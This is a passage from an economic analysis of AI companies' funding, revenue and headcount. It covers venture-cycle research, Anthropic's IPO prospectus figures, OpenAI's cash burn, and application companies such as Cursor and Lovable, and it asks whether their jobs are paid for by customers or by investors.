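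The state of the funding market when a company starts also matters. Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf (2013), in *Investment cycles and startup innovation*, found that startups which raised their first money in hot markets were more likely to go bankrupt. But those that went public were worth more on the day they listed, and had more patents and more citations to their patents. Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf conclude that investors in hot markets back riskier companies, not just worse ones, which would explain both the extra failures and the few bigger successes.

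Their 2011 working paper covers 14,667 American startups that raised their first round between 1980 and 2004, about 10% of which went public. A hot market might only reflect the arrival of good but risky ideas, so the researchers needed a predictor of funding that was unrelated to the ideas available at the time. They used the number of venture-backed companies that had gone public nine to twelve quarters earlier. Those listings make it easier for investors to raise new funds, which they start to spend two or three years later. The pattern held, even among the 250 most active investors, so inexperienced newcomers can't be the only cause.

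In a 2015 talk under the same title, Rhodes-Kropf said that 50% of venture-backed companies fail and that 10% of investments make 85% of the returns. A fund can therefore accept many failures, but an employee, like a founder, depends on only one company.

Bai finds that a doubling of local venture funding at the time someone joins a startup raises their chance of leaving within two years by 3.5 percentage points, from an average of about 41%. These hires are also less likely to be working at any current or formerly venture-backed company, including Google and Amazon, two years later, so most of them aren't just moving to a better startup. Acquisitions and public offerings don't explain the departures either.

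Engineers and scientists who join in a hot market also fall the equivalent of about nine months behind in their careers over five years, while people in business and management roles are much less affected. Bai thinks this is because technical staff learn skills tied to a particular technology, which may lose its value if the startup fails. If the same holds in AI, the engineers startups are competing hardest to recruit could be the most affected.

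### Large rounds and small teams

All these studies treat funding and staffing as closely connected, because most startups spend investors' money mainly on people. Many AI companies, especially those that train their own models, spend a large part of it on compute instead.

Discovery Loop is an extreme case. A Reuters report carried by BNN Bloomberg (2026) confirmed the size of the seed round that Dean had announced on 2 December. Dean says the company has 43 staff, about ten times as many as the median seed company on Carta, but it has raised $28m for each of them. If each cost $2m a year, the team would cost $86m a year and the round would last nearly 14 years.

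Dean says he raised the money to build a team and pursue the company's mission quickly. He gives no breakdown, but the salaries of 43 people can't explain a round of this size, and much of the rest will presumably go on compute. The company already runs experiments at a scale that Dean compares with much larger organisations, and its software agents have completed more than 5,000 automated rounds of improvement on its models and systems. He also says its staff are at least ten times as productive as those he has seen elsewhere, "based on various metrics" that he doesn't name. If that is even partly right, the company may never need to hire in proportion to its funding.

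Recursive Superintelligence, a London company that wants AI systems to improve themselves, had fewer than 30 staff when it announced its funding in May, according to Tech.eu's *Recursive Superintelligence emerges from stealth with $650M raise* (2026). The investors included the chipmakers Nvidia and AMD. If the company spends some of the money on their chips, the financing is circular, and the resulting hiring may be at the chipmakers and data centres rather than at the startup.

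The pattern is older than the current wave of seed rounds. In 2023, The Information listed the staff numbers of four AI companies alongside the total amounts they had raised. The table compares them with the two newer companies.

| Company | Date | Total raised | Staff | Raised per employee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discovery Loop | December 2026 | $1.2bn | 43 | $28m |
| Anthropic | 2023 | over $7bn | 300 | over $23m |
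| Recursive Superintelligence | May 2026 | over $650m | under 30 | over $21m |
| OpenAI | 2023 | $11bn | 770 | $14m |
| Cohere | 2023 | $435m | 275 | $1.6m |
| Synthesia | 2023 | $156m | 300 | $0.5m |

Anthropic grew from 85 to 300 employees that year, and Synthesia, which makes software for creating videos, grew from 139 to 300. Anthropic had raised about 45 times as much money. Cohere develops large language models, as Anthropic does, but had raised only $1.6m per employee. Funding per employee depends on how much compute a company wants to buy and how long ago it raised the money, not simply on whether it trains models. A company that closed its round last week has spent almost none of it, so its funding per employee will look high for a while whatever it plans to do.

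Large rounds can still lead to large payrolls later. Anthropic had about 5,300 employees by September 2026, but by then it also had billions of dollars in sales, so its early rounds don't fully explain its headcount. Discovery Loop is hiring too, and reached 43 people in under four months.

### What this means for the hiring test

The first of the three tests is whether a company's hiring follows its revenue or its funding rounds. Bertoni and colleagues found that headcount normally jumps just after a first round. This happens at companies that later succeed as well as at those that fail, so it is not a sign of a bubble. Revenue per employee a year or two later is a better guide, because by then the new salespeople have had time to sell something.

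For later rounds, the count should start several months before the closing date. Davila and his colleagues found that staff numbers were already rising by then, so counting only the hires made after the round would miss some of those it paid for. The count should also take into account how fast sales were growing at the time. In the example of the firm that grew from 50 staff to 100, a large customer was paying for 80 of the jobs, so those would have existed without the round. If investors withdrew, the other 20 would be the most exposed, unless the people in them had brought in enough new sales to cover their own pay.

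The test works less well for companies that spend heavily on compute, because their spending can grow while headcount stays small. For them, revenue should be compared with payroll and compute together. Judged by headcount alone, Discovery Loop looks like a cautious employer, since its cash could support its team for years. But investors appear to be paying for all 43 jobs, because Dean says the company has only begun to share early results with a small group of companies and mentions no revenue. How long the investors' money lasts will depend mainly on how much compute the company buys.

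## What the model developers earn and spend

Discovery Loop has a lot of money and no reported sales. Anthropic was close to that position in 2023, but it has since found customers, and its accounts now show how much of its payroll their money covers. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it filed on 26 October before first selling shares to the public, includes accounts to the end of June. Anthropic amended the prospectus a week after filing it to add the third quarter, July to September.

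### Anthropic's sales and staff

Anthropic's revenue grew from $41 million in 2023 to $386 million in 2024 and $4.6 billion in 2025, according to IANS's *AI firm Anthropic files for Nasdaq IPO, reports $16.3 billion half-year revenue* (2026). It was $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, 14 times as much as a year earlier, and $17.0 billion in the third quarter alone. Headcount has grown quickly, but much more slowly than sales. The 2023 headcount in this table comes from Pasricha's *The Hiring Boom at AI Companies*, and the later ones come from the prospectus.

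| Date | Staff | Revenue, previous 12 months | Revenue per employee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2023 | 300 | $41m | $0.1m |
| End of 2024 | about 940 | $386m | $0.4m |
| September 2025 | about 2,000 (implied) | under $3bn | $1.4m |
| September 2026 | about 5,300 | $35.3bn | $6.6m |

EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026) took the last two ratios from the prospectus. Anthropic divides its revenue from the previous 12 months by its headcount at the end of that period. The choice of period matters a lot because the company is growing so fast. If sales continued at the third-quarter rate for a year, the same 5,300 people would bring in $12.8 million each.

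At the end of 2024, investors were clearly paying for Anthropic's jobs. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, calculates that the company spent $2.51 on compute for every dollar of revenue in the first quarter of 2025, so sales did not cover even its computing costs. Revenue overtook compute spending sometime between the third quarter of 2025 and the first quarter of 2026. In the year to September 2026, headcount grew by roughly 3,300, which is most of the present staff, while revenue rose at least twelvefold. Anthropic therefore passes the first test, whether hiring follows revenue, for the past year, but fails it for 2023 and 2024, when investment came before sales.

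Fried (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's massive — and wild — IPO prospectus*, compared Anthropic's revenue per employee with that of other large companies. Nvidia was slightly ahead of Anthropic at $7.2 million, and Supermicro, which builds servers, was behind at $5.6 million. But Supermicro must buy the chips for its servers, and Anthropic must rent the computers that run its models, so neither keeps most of that money. Epoch AI cautions that revenue per employee depends heavily on the industry.

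A fairer measure subtracts compute first, which leaves Anthropic $7.1 billion for the third quarter, or about $1.3 million per employee. Kabir (2026), in *Anthropic’s employee bill hit $1.7 billion in one quarter*, put the average cost of an employee at about $107,000 a month, or $320,000 for the quarter. He appears to have divided by the 5,300 people employed at the end of September, so the true average is a little higher. After paying for all its compute, Anthropic had about four times what its staff cost.

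### Why an $80.7 billion loss used almost no cash

Anthropic's net loss for the first half of 2026 was $80.7 billion, while its operating loss was only $693 million. Most of the gap comes from convertible notes, which are loans that the lender can exchange for shares. Suppose an investor lends a company $10 billion and can exchange the loan for shares worth $10 billion. If the company's valuation doubles, those shares are worth $20 billion, so the company's obligation to the investor grows by $10 billion. Accounting rules require the company to record that increase as a loss, even though it has paid out no money.

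The other shareholders bear the cost, because they will own a smaller part of the company once the lenders convert. The investor records a gain. In *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, capefearadvisors cites Amazon, which reported a $12.3 billion increase in one quarter, mainly from its Anthropic shares. Anthropic's net loss therefore grows when its value rises, and it would record a collapse in its value as a profit.

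The operating loss also includes non-cash expenses, mainly pay in shares. The table shows the steps from the operating loss to the net loss and to the cash that the business generated. The fourth and fifth rows are calculated from the published totals.

| First half of 2026, $bn | To net loss | To cash |
|---|---|---|
| Operating loss | −0.7 | −0.7 |
| Rise in value of convertible notes and similar | −72.4 | 0 |
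| Charges on other financing agreements | −8.7 | 0 |
| Pay in shares and non-cash gifts to charity | 0 (already counted) | +2.3 |
| Interest, timing of payments and the rest | +1.1 | +2.3 |
| **Result** | **−80.7** | **+3.9** |

Anthropic's operations generated $3.9 billion in cash in that half-year, after using $1.5 billion in the first half of 2025. *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT* (Franzen, 2026) reports that the company attributed part of the improvement to the timing of payments from customers and to suppliers. A fast-growing company usually owes its suppliers more each month than the month before, which temporarily raises its cash, but this effect ends when growth stops. Without the last row, the business generated about $1.6 billion, which is also the figure that Anthropic reports as its adjusted operating income.

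Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, notes that Anthropic had raised $141 billion and still held $131 billion, and concludes that it has spent very little. Most of the money was new, with $110.8 billion coming from financing in the first half of 2026, but he is right that the company has used little of it. The difference of about $10 billion is small for five years of building large AI models, and OpenAI expects to use more than four times as much in 2026 alone.

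### Where the money goes

Franzen gives the main costs for the first half of 2026. Here they are as shares of the $16.3 billion in revenue.

| Cost | $bn | Share of revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Compute and infrastructure | 8.95 | 55% |
| Sales, marketing and partnerships | 3.17 | 19% |
| Personnel | 3.15 | 19% |
| Everything else | 1.71 | 11% |
| **Total** | **16.98** | **104%** |

Even the 19% for personnel overstates what staff cost in cash. EconoTimes reports that personnel expenses rose by 486% in a year, and that Anthropic linked $1.9 billion of the rise to pay in shares and only $510 million to pay in cash. Pay in shares was therefore at least $1.9 billion, and it can't have been much more than $2.3 billion, because that figure also includes the gifts to charity. This leaves $0.8 billion to $1.3 billion for salaries and other staff costs, or 5% to 8% of revenue.

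Customers' payments easily cover Anthropic's salaries, but shareholders fund most of what its employees earn. When a company pays an engineer in new shares, every existing shareholder owns a slightly smaller part of it. The engineer accepts because investors value the shares highly. If the share price halved, the company would have to hand out twice as many shares, pay more in cash or accept that some people would leave. Paying everyone entirely in cash would have cost Anthropic another $1.9 billion to $2.3 billion in the first half of 2026. It would still have generated at least $1.6 billion from operations, though the timing of payments raised that figure.

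Anthropic estimates that it spent less than a third of its compute bill on serving customers and most of the rest on research and development, according to Downing (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. If only the compute that serves customers counts as a direct cost, that cost is less than 18% of revenue and the gross margin is above 80%. If all compute counts, the gross margin is 45%. The gap between these margins is far wider than any uncertainty about payroll. Both margins leave out other direct costs, such as the fees that cloud companies charge for selling Anthropic's models.

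### The third quarter

Anthropic made its first operating profit in the second quarter of 2026 and lost money again in the third. Sacra's company profile *Anthropic* includes the third-quarter accounts, and Nolan reported the earlier margins.

| 2026 | First quarter | Second quarter | Third quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $4.7bn | $11.6bn | $17.0bn |
| Compute and infrastructure | $3.4bn | $5.6bn | $9.9bn |
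| Operating profit or loss | −$1.7bn | +$1.0bn | −$0.6bn |
| Adjusted operating margin | −13% | 19% | 15% |
| Compute per dollar of revenue | $0.72 | $0.48 | $0.58 |

Anthropic gave two main explanations for the loss in the amendment, quoted in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). It spent $5.0 billion on compute hired at short notice, which costs much more than compute under long contracts, and it took a $2.0 billion charge for matching employees' donations to charity. The charge uses no cash, and without it the company would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion.

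Compute spending is more worrying. Between the second and third quarters, Anthropic's revenue rose by $5.4 billion and its compute spending by $4.3 billion, so about 80 cents of each extra dollar went on computers. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reported that quarterly revenue growth fell from 144% to 47%. Price cuts and discounts reduced revenue by about $600 million. At 47% a quarter, revenue would still more than quadruple in a year.

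Kabir's figure for Anthropic's personnel costs, $1.7 billion, is only slightly above the average of the previous two quarters. Revenue had doubled, so the share of it going to staff fell to about 10%. Hiring did not push Anthropic back into a loss.

### Compute contracts that run until 2045

Anthropic can avoid the high price of short-term compute by signing longer contracts, and it has signed many. One equipment lease commits it to about $125.2 billion in rent over five years, before interest. That is more than $2 billion a month, so six weeks of this rent would cover all of the company's staff costs, including shares, for the first half of 2026.

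Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic files for Nasdaq IPO with $16.3bn in first-half revenue*, noted that the company's October prospectus left the total of its computing commitments blank. Readers who added up the individual contracts got totals from $637 billion to about $800 billion. The November amendment put the figure at $895.4 billion. Sacra reports that $69.8 billion of this falls due in the year to September 2027, and about half of the total before 2031. Nearly all the rest falls due between 2031 and 2045. By comparison, customers had signed contracts for $13.8 billion of future purchases. Most of Anthropic's sales are usage-based, so customers can stop buying long before its computing payments end.

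Most of the equipment belongs to other companies. Anthropic spent only $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026, but by the end of June it had signed about $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet begun, according to *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026). The landlords and chip suppliers borrow against Anthropic's promise to pay.

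Some suppliers also lend Anthropic the money to pay them, which is a form of circular financing. The chipmaker Broadcom will lend Anthropic up to $42 billion to lease its chips, according to KSL's *Broadcom to lend Anthropic up to $42 billion to lease its chips*. The interest is 9% a year, and Anthropic adds it to the debt instead of paying it in cash, according to documents attached to the prospectus (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*). If Anthropic put off $1 billion of rent on these terms for five years, it would owe about $1.5 billion. In the meantime, it can spend its customers' cash on other things, including salaries, so its cash flow can look healthier than its costs justify.

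Payroll is much easier to reduce than spending on computing capacity. An American employer can usually dismiss people within a few months with some severance pay, but Anthropic must pay for much of its contracted capacity whether it uses it or not. Missing certain payments could also put it in default on other agreements. If sales fell, staff would therefore be among the first costs that managers could cut.

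The developers would not save much by dismissing staff. If the split between shares and cash was the same in the third quarter as in the first half, Anthropic's staff cost it roughly $2 billion to $3 billion a year in cash. Dismissing half of them would save $1 billion or so, against $69.8 billion due on the contracts in the next 12 months. Its short-term compute costs $5 billion a quarter, so letting that lapse would save much more. Its agreement with SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, which also sells compute, could reach $3.1 billion a month, and Fried notes that either side can cancel with 90 days' notice. Anthropic's margins should improve as it replaces short-term compute with cheaper long contracts, but it will have less compute spending left that it can cut, and the pressure to cut payroll in a bad year will grow.

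### OpenAI

OpenAI had about $13 billion of revenue in 2025 and spent $34 billion, or about $2.60 for every dollar of revenue. That ratio can fall quickly, as Anthropic's did. Anthropic spent about $2.80 per dollar of revenue in the first half of 2025 and was close to breaking even a year later. OpenAI's net loss exceeded its operating loss by roughly $40 billion, for the same accounting reasons that Anthropic's did.

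According to capefearadvisors, close to half of the $34 billion went to Microsoft, which is OpenAI's largest compute supplier and owns part of the company. Some of Microsoft's investment therefore came back to it as sales. By the same account, Microsoft received about 81% of OpenAI's cost of revenue, which is what OpenAI spends directly on serving customers.

The two companies' finances moved apart in 2026.

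| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue, 2025 | $4.6bn | about $13bn |
| Latest revenue run rate | about $80bn (October, Sacra's estimate) | about $50bn (November) |
| Cash from the business, 2026 | +$6.6bn in nine months | −$45bn expected for the year |

The OpenAI figures for 2026 come from *OpenAI makes revenue its 'north star' ahead of its planned IPO* (Constantin, 2026). The two cash figures may not cover exactly the same things, because forecasts of cash burn often include spending on buildings and equipment, but different definitions are unlikely to explain a gap this large. OpenAI's cash burn works out at $3.75 billion a month and its customers pay it about $4.2 billion, so it appears to be spending nearly two dollars for each one it receives.

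OpenAI's run rate was also nearly 20% below its target, which must have been around $62 billion. The shortfall is about $1 billion a month. Unless OpenAI spends less than planned, it will have to raise that money from investors, and it is struggling to close a $20 billion funding round.

OpenAI's headcount is harder to establish than its revenue. Epoch AI, which tracks both companies, has had to assume that staff numbers kept growing at the pace of the previous six months, because reported headcounts lag behind reported revenue. An exact number would make little difference, since even 10,000 people paid $500,000 each in cash would cost $5 billion a year, a ninth of the expected cash burn. Most of OpenAI's cash must be going on compute, so its jobs depend on whether investors will keep funding it.

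The best evidence of OpenAI's hiring plans is indirect. In March, Epoch AI counted four times as many sales and related jobs as research jobs on the company's careers page. On 3 December its president, Greg Brockman, told staff that the company's most important measure is now "time-discounted revenue", which gives money more weight the sooner it arrives. A project that would earn $100 million next quarter could therefore rank above one that would earn $110 million in two years. He asked staff to plan around six months instead of two years, and to stop chasing figures, such as weekly users, that still have to be turned into sales.

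Managers who follow this memo will find it easier to justify hiring a salesperson than someone whose product is two years away. Brockman exempted some long-term work, including drug discovery and the most advanced reasoning models. OpenAI reported that its run rate from business customers doubled in the third quarter and that its advertising business is growing fast. The company may therefore be short of its target mainly because the target was high. But OpenAI would have had less reason to shorten its horizon to six months if it were comfortable with its funding.

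### Cohere, a smaller developer

Pasricha's figures show that in 2023 Cohere, a Canadian company that sells language models to businesses, had almost as many staff as Anthropic but about a sixteenth of the funding. At an assumed $300,000 per person, Cohere's payroll would have been $83 million a year. All the money it had raised would have covered a little over five years of wages, with nothing left for compute. The same calculation for Anthropic gives more than 75 years.

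Hiring or dismissing 100 people would noticeably change how long the cash lasts at a company of Cohere's size. Staff at smaller developers are probably more at risk from a fall in funding than staff at the largest ones, even though the largest ones burn far more cash.

### Two readings of Anthropic's accounts

Tomasz Tunguz of the venture firm Theory Ventures, whom Fried quotes, thinks the prospectus supports both a very high valuation and a much lower one. In favour of the higher valuation, Anthropic grew quickly at a high margin and has made an operating profit. Half of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue, pay it at least $100,000 a year. Anthropic accounted for less than 0.1% of those customers' total expenses in the third quarter, so they could afford to buy much more.

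On the other side, Tunguz cites the compute commitments and the lack of any guarantee that customers will stay. Five customers provided about a quarter of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026. Nearly half of first-half revenue came through the online marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which are also Anthropic's investors, suppliers and competitors. Anthropic warns that its losses will continue and that revenue might stop growing.

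Much of the disagreement is about how to treat the $6 billion or more of first-half compute that did not serve customers. If Anthropic could stop most of this research and keep its customers, its operating margin would be above 30%, and investors would be paying only for faster growth. If customers would leave within months for a better model, research is a running cost like electricity, and the company has only just been covering its costs. The third-quarter slowdown lends some support to the second view. Mowshowitz attributes much of it to disappointing Anthropic models and a strong rival from OpenAI, though he also mentions claims that it was seasonal.

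If the pessimists were right and Anthropic's revenue stayed at its third-quarter level, about $68 billion a year, the company could keep paying its staff until about the middle of 2029. It had $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, before its share sale. Its contracts would cost $70 billion in the first year and other cash costs would be about $18 billion, leaving a shortfall of $20 billion. After that, the contracts average about $116 billion a year until the end of 2030, and the shortfall would be about $66 billion a year. If revenue fell by a third and stayed there, the money would run out in the autumn of 2028.

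This calculation assumes that Anthropic would buy no compute beyond its contracts, cancel none of them and borrow nothing from Broadcom. It also leaves out cloud fees, which would fall with sales, so the company could probably last longer. Its managers would cut jobs before the money ran out, but they would probably have at least a year to decide what to do.

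## What AI application companies earn and spend

Some of Anthropic's and OpenAI's revenue comes from companies that sell AI applications. When a programmer asks a coding assistant to fix a bug, the company selling the assistant usually passes the request to a model developer and pays for the answer. Older software firms don't have this expense. Once they have written a program, an extra customer costs them a little server time and some support. They routinely have gross margins of 70–80%, according to Newcomer, a newsletter on startups.

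An application company's costs rise as customers use its product more, even if they pay a flat monthly fee. In mid-2025 the coding assistant Cursor changed its $20 monthly plan so that the fee bought model use at the model developers' public prices, enough for about 225 requests to Anthropic's Sonnet 4 at nine cents each. Without the limit, a subscriber making 500 requests a month could have cost Cursor up to $44. But some subscribers ran out after a few prompts and faced unexpected charges. Cursor's chief executive apologised and offered refunds, according to the job-search site Simplify.

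Costs are harder to predict when software agents do long tasks. ICONIQ describes a company that budgeted ten cents for each run of an internal workflow but paid more than $1.50, because the agents kept retrying and correcting themselves. If the company had sold the workflow for 50 cents a run, it would have expected an 80% gross margin and instead lost more than a dollar on each run. In ICONIQ's survey, the share of companies that charge by usage rose from 35% to 42% in six months. Charging by usage protects the margin but makes it easier for customers to cut their spending.

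### How many people the revenue can support

A company that lives on its customers' money can pay staff only from what remains after the cost of serving those customers:

**Supportable headcount = revenue × gross margin ÷ yearly cost per employee**

A company with $10m of revenue and a gross margin of 80% has $8m of gross profit. If each employee costs $240,000 a year, as at the invented firm, that pays for about 33 people. With a margin of 40%, the company has $4m, which pays for about 16. Both headcounts are upper limits, because the same money also has to cover rent, advertising and experiments with new models.

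By the same formula, each employee has to bring in $300,000 of revenue at an 80% margin, $600,000 at 40% and $960,000 at 25%. An AI company can therefore have twice the revenue per employee of an older software firm yet be no better able to pay its staff.

The hypothetical firm has a revenue run rate of $7.2m and a 50% margin, which is enough to pay for 15 employees. It has 50, so investors pay for the other 35.

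The result is only as accurate as the gross margin used to calculate it. Some startups record part of their spending on models as marketing, according to The Information, which names Cursor as an example. This can be reasonable for free trials, which are a kind of advertising. If the invented firm moved $0.1m of its monthly $0.3m model bill to marketing, its gross margin would rise from 50% to 67% and the formula would then give 20 people, but the firm would have no more cash.

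### What investors' surveys show

ICONIQ's July 2026 survey put the average gross margin on AI products at 45% in 2025. The executives surveyed expected 53% in 2026 and 59% in 2027. Companies that only build applications have lower margins. ICONIQ's previous survey, reported in Upstarts Media's *Exclusive Data*, put their margin at 33% in 2024 and 38% in 2025, with 45% expected in 2026.

These margins cover only AI products, and most of the companies also sell ordinary software. AI products made up 32% of their revenue in 2025, and the executives expect 53% in 2027. If the rest of their revenue earns an 80% margin, the companies' overall margin would be about 69% in both years, because AI products would become more profitable but would also replace software with higher margins.

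These companies could therefore become better able to pay staff only by raising revenue per employee. SaaStr's *The Builder's Economy* (2026) cites ICONIQ figures of $270,000 per employee in 2025 and a projected $496,000 in 2027 for the fast-growing companies in the survey, about 11% above their peers. At a 69% margin, revenue per employee after direct costs would have been $186,000 in 2025, about three-quarters of the $240,000 an employee costs. In 2027 it would be $342,000, well above that cost. But a company that doubled its staff over the two years would have to multiply its revenue by 3.7 to reach the 2027 figure.

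*State of AI 2025*, a report by the venture capital firm Bessemer Venture Partners, divides successful AI startups into Supernovas and Shooting Stars. Supernovas reached an average annual revenue run rate of $40 million in their first year of sales and $125 million in their second, while Shooting Stars took four years to pass $100 million. The Supernovas' gross margin averaged about 25%, compared with 60% for the Shooting Stars, and many Supernovas had negative margins.

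Gross profit per employee in this table is revenue per employee multiplied by gross margin, and is the amount available to pay each person. The figures for older software firms and AI-native companies come from a 2026 Sapphire Ventures report, which SaaStr's *Top 10 Learnings from Sapphire Ventures 2026 Software x AI Report* summarises. Sapphire gives ranges, so the table uses the middle for older firms and the bottom for AI-native ones.

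| Group | Revenue per employee | Gross margin | Gross profit per employee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older software firms | $250,000 | 80% | $200,000 |
| Shooting Stars | $164,000 | 60% | $98,000 |
| Supernovas | $1,133,000 | 25% | $283,000 |
| AI-native companies, low end | $1,000,000 | 40% | $400,000 |

The Supernovas have nearly seven times the Shooting Stars' revenue per employee but less than three times their gross profit per employee. The Supernovas' gross profit per employee is just about enough to cover an employee who costs $240,000. The Shooting Stars' covers about 40% of that cost, and investors presumably pay the rest. The Shooting Stars also have more staff per dollar of sales than older software firms do, so they may have hired ahead of revenue, though these averages can't show this.

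All three surveys come from firms that make money when AI startups rise in value. ICONIQ acknowledges in its disclaimer that conflicts of interest "may be significant" and that some of the companies are in its own portfolio. The executives also report their own margins, and two of ICONIQ's three figures are forecasts. I would still give the 2026 forecast some weight, because the previous survey, half a year earlier, produced almost the same number, 52%.

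Selection bias distorts these figures more than optimism does. Surveys leave out companies that ran out of money. Bessemer's Supernova averages rest on only ten startups, according to Next Big Teng's *The State of AI 2025*, and the figures are more than a year old. Sapphire counts over 80 AI-native companies with run rates above $100 million, but its list mixes startups such as Harvey, which sells AI tools to lawyers, with the much older Palantir and with products such as GitHub Copilot that belong to larger companies. The fast growers in ICONIQ's broader sample had $270,000 of revenue per employee, within the $200,000 to $300,000 that Sapphire gives for older software firms. The typical AI application company probably has revenue per employee much closer to that range than to $1 million.

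### Cursor

Anysphere, which makes Cursor, is the best-documented application company, though its figures come from press reports and estimates rather than published accounts. Silicon Canals collected most of the run rates below.

| Date | Revenue run rate | Gross margin | Staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-2025 | $500m | negative | about 150 |
| November 2025 to January 2026 | $1bn (November) | −23% | – |
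| Spring 2026 | $2.7bn | slightly positive | – |
| June 2026 | $4bn | – | about 700 |

The June headcount comes from 鲍's profile for the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, *“AI编程新贵”Cursor来时路*. Cursor's staff grew nearly fivefold in about a year while its run rate grew eightfold, so it appears to pass the first test, which is whether hiring follows revenue.

But a margin of −23% means that Cursor spent $1.23 on serving customers for every dollar they paid. At November's run rate, that is a loss of $230 million a year before salaries, so the formula gives a negative headcount. Investors were covering all the salaries and part of customers' use of the models. Cursor could afford this for a time, because in 2025 it had about $1 billion in cash, and a source told Newcomer that it was burning a single-digit amount a month, presumably in millions.

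Cursor's suppliers were also its rivals. At one point in its early days, Cursor's purchases made up 40–50% of Anthropic's revenue, according to an employee familiar with the figures, whom 鲍 cites from other press reports. Anthropic then released its own coding assistant, Claude Code, whose run rate had reached $2.5 billion by February 2026, about $500 million more than Cursor's. In January 2026 Cursor's chief executive, Michael Truell, called an urgent all-staff meeting and said the company had to build its own models. Its engineers built the Composer family of models from Kimi, an open model by the Chinese company Moonshot AI.

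By April Cursor had a slightly positive gross margin, which Sacra attributes to Composer and to sending more requests to cheaper models. Large corporate accounts were profitable, but Cursor still lost money on individual developers. Engineers can also save money by changing how they use the models. *Agent swarms and the new model economics* (Lin, 2026), a post on Cursor's own blog, describes teams of agents that rebuilt the database program SQLite from scratch. With better coordination, the teams reached similar quality at a fraction of the cost.

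Gross margin can improve in this way without total costs falling, because companies usually count training a model as research and not as a cost of serving customers. Truell's company, Cursor, needed far more compute to train its models, and 鲍 reports that it had struggled to raise money. In April it gave SpaceX the option to buy it for $60 billion, or to pay it $10 billion and provide computing capacity. SpaceX chose to buy it in June, according to Reuters' *SpaceX to buy AI coding startup Cursor for US$60 billion* (2026). Cursor's investors and staff got double the company's valuation of five months earlier, and Cursor got priority access to compute at cost or at a subsidised price, according to PitchBook's sceptical note on the deal, *SpaceX x Cursor* (2026). So Cursor still needed a rich owner, despite earning millions of dollars in revenue per employee. SpaceX now includes Cursor in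 its AI revenue, along with computing leases and the chatbot Grok (Gerut, *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company*, 2026), so Cursor's own margin is hard to follow.

Payroll was never Cursor's main problem. Its 700 people would cost $168 million a year at $240,000 each. At a run rate of $4 billion, a gross margin of just over 4% would cover that. If they cost $500,000 each, which may be more realistic for San Francisco engineers, the margin would need to be about 9%. Each percentage point of margin is worth $40 million a year, so at the lower cost per person, dismissing half the staff would save about as much as raising the margin by two points.

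Raising prices is one way to get those points, but customers can leave. *Cursor price hikes push enterprises to Claude Code, and beyond* (Constantin, 2026) reported in July that some corporate customers were moving to Claude Code, and others to free open-source tools that cut their coding bills by up to 97%. Suppliers can leave too. OpenAI stopped supplying Cursor in September, after the SpaceX deal, because it didn't trust Elon Musk's company to keep to its terms. OpenAI had expected more than $1 billion a year from Cursor, according to Simplify, citing Wired. That bill would have been about six times Cursor's payroll at $240,000 per employee.

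### Lovable and Cognition

Lovable, a Swedish company whose product turns written descriptions into working apps, grew from 45 employees in July 2025 to 146 in March 2026. *The Keys to AI-Native Software Company Hypergrowth* (Rike and Buchanan, 2026), citing TechCrunch, reports that its annual revenue run rate rose from $100 million to more than $400 million over the same period. Revenue per employee rose from about $2.2 million to $2.7 million. At $240,000 each, the 146 employees would cost $35 million a year, which a gross margin of 9% would cover. Lovable told TechCrunch that it added $100 million of the run rate in a single month, so it is too early to tell whether that revenue will last.

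Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, has grown its sales quickly while losing a lot of cash. *AI coding startup Cognition raises $2B at $48B valuation* (Riley, 2026) reported that the company raised $2 billion in September 2026 at a valuation of $48 billion, when its revenue was close to $900 million. A month earlier, The Information's *Inside Cognition's Booming Growth, High Cash Burn* described surging revenue at Cognition and several other application companies, and presented this as some reassurance that startups can grow despite competition from Anthropic and OpenAI.

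Revenue grew faster than staff at both Lovable and Cursor. Startups with the opposite pattern have little reason to publish both figures together, so the examples in the press are a poor guide to how common each pattern is.

### Efficiency or a bill to someone else

Very high revenue per employee is good evidence of efficiency when a company keeps most of that revenue. By Bessemer's and Sapphire's figures, the Supernovas have about 4.5 times the revenue per employee of older software firms, but only about 1.4 times the gross profit per employee, because most of the extra revenue goes to suppliers.

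Cursor's run rate in June works out at $5.7 million per employee, not far below the $6.6 million in Anthropic's prospectus. But Anthropic had about $1.3 million per employee left in one quarter after paying for all its compute. If Cursor's margin were 5%, it would have less than $300,000 per employee left in a year.

Some of the efficiency is real. Kim and Koning found that startups with AI in the product had smaller teams, and when a model takes over invoices from clerks, the company replaces wages with a smaller model bill. Even after model costs, Sapphire's AI-native companies have at least twice the gross profit per employee of the older firms, assuming the low ends of its ranges go together and the high ends do too. Spending also shifts less from staff to models at ordinary companies than at Cursor. According to SaaStr's *The Execution Era of AI*, which reports ICONIQ's January figures,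 staff fall from 32% to 26% of spending as products grow, while running the models rises from 20% to 23%, so staff are still the larger cost.

Optimists expect AI application companies to spend less on models over time. *The moat is moot* (Nicolas, 2026), a blog post that draws on the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz and on Epoch AI, reports that the price of a given level of model ability falls about tenfold a year, or thirteenfold by another estimate. If the Supernovas' direct costs only halved while their prices and customers' usage stayed the same, their gross margin would rise from 25% to over 60%, and their gross profit per employee would be $700,000.

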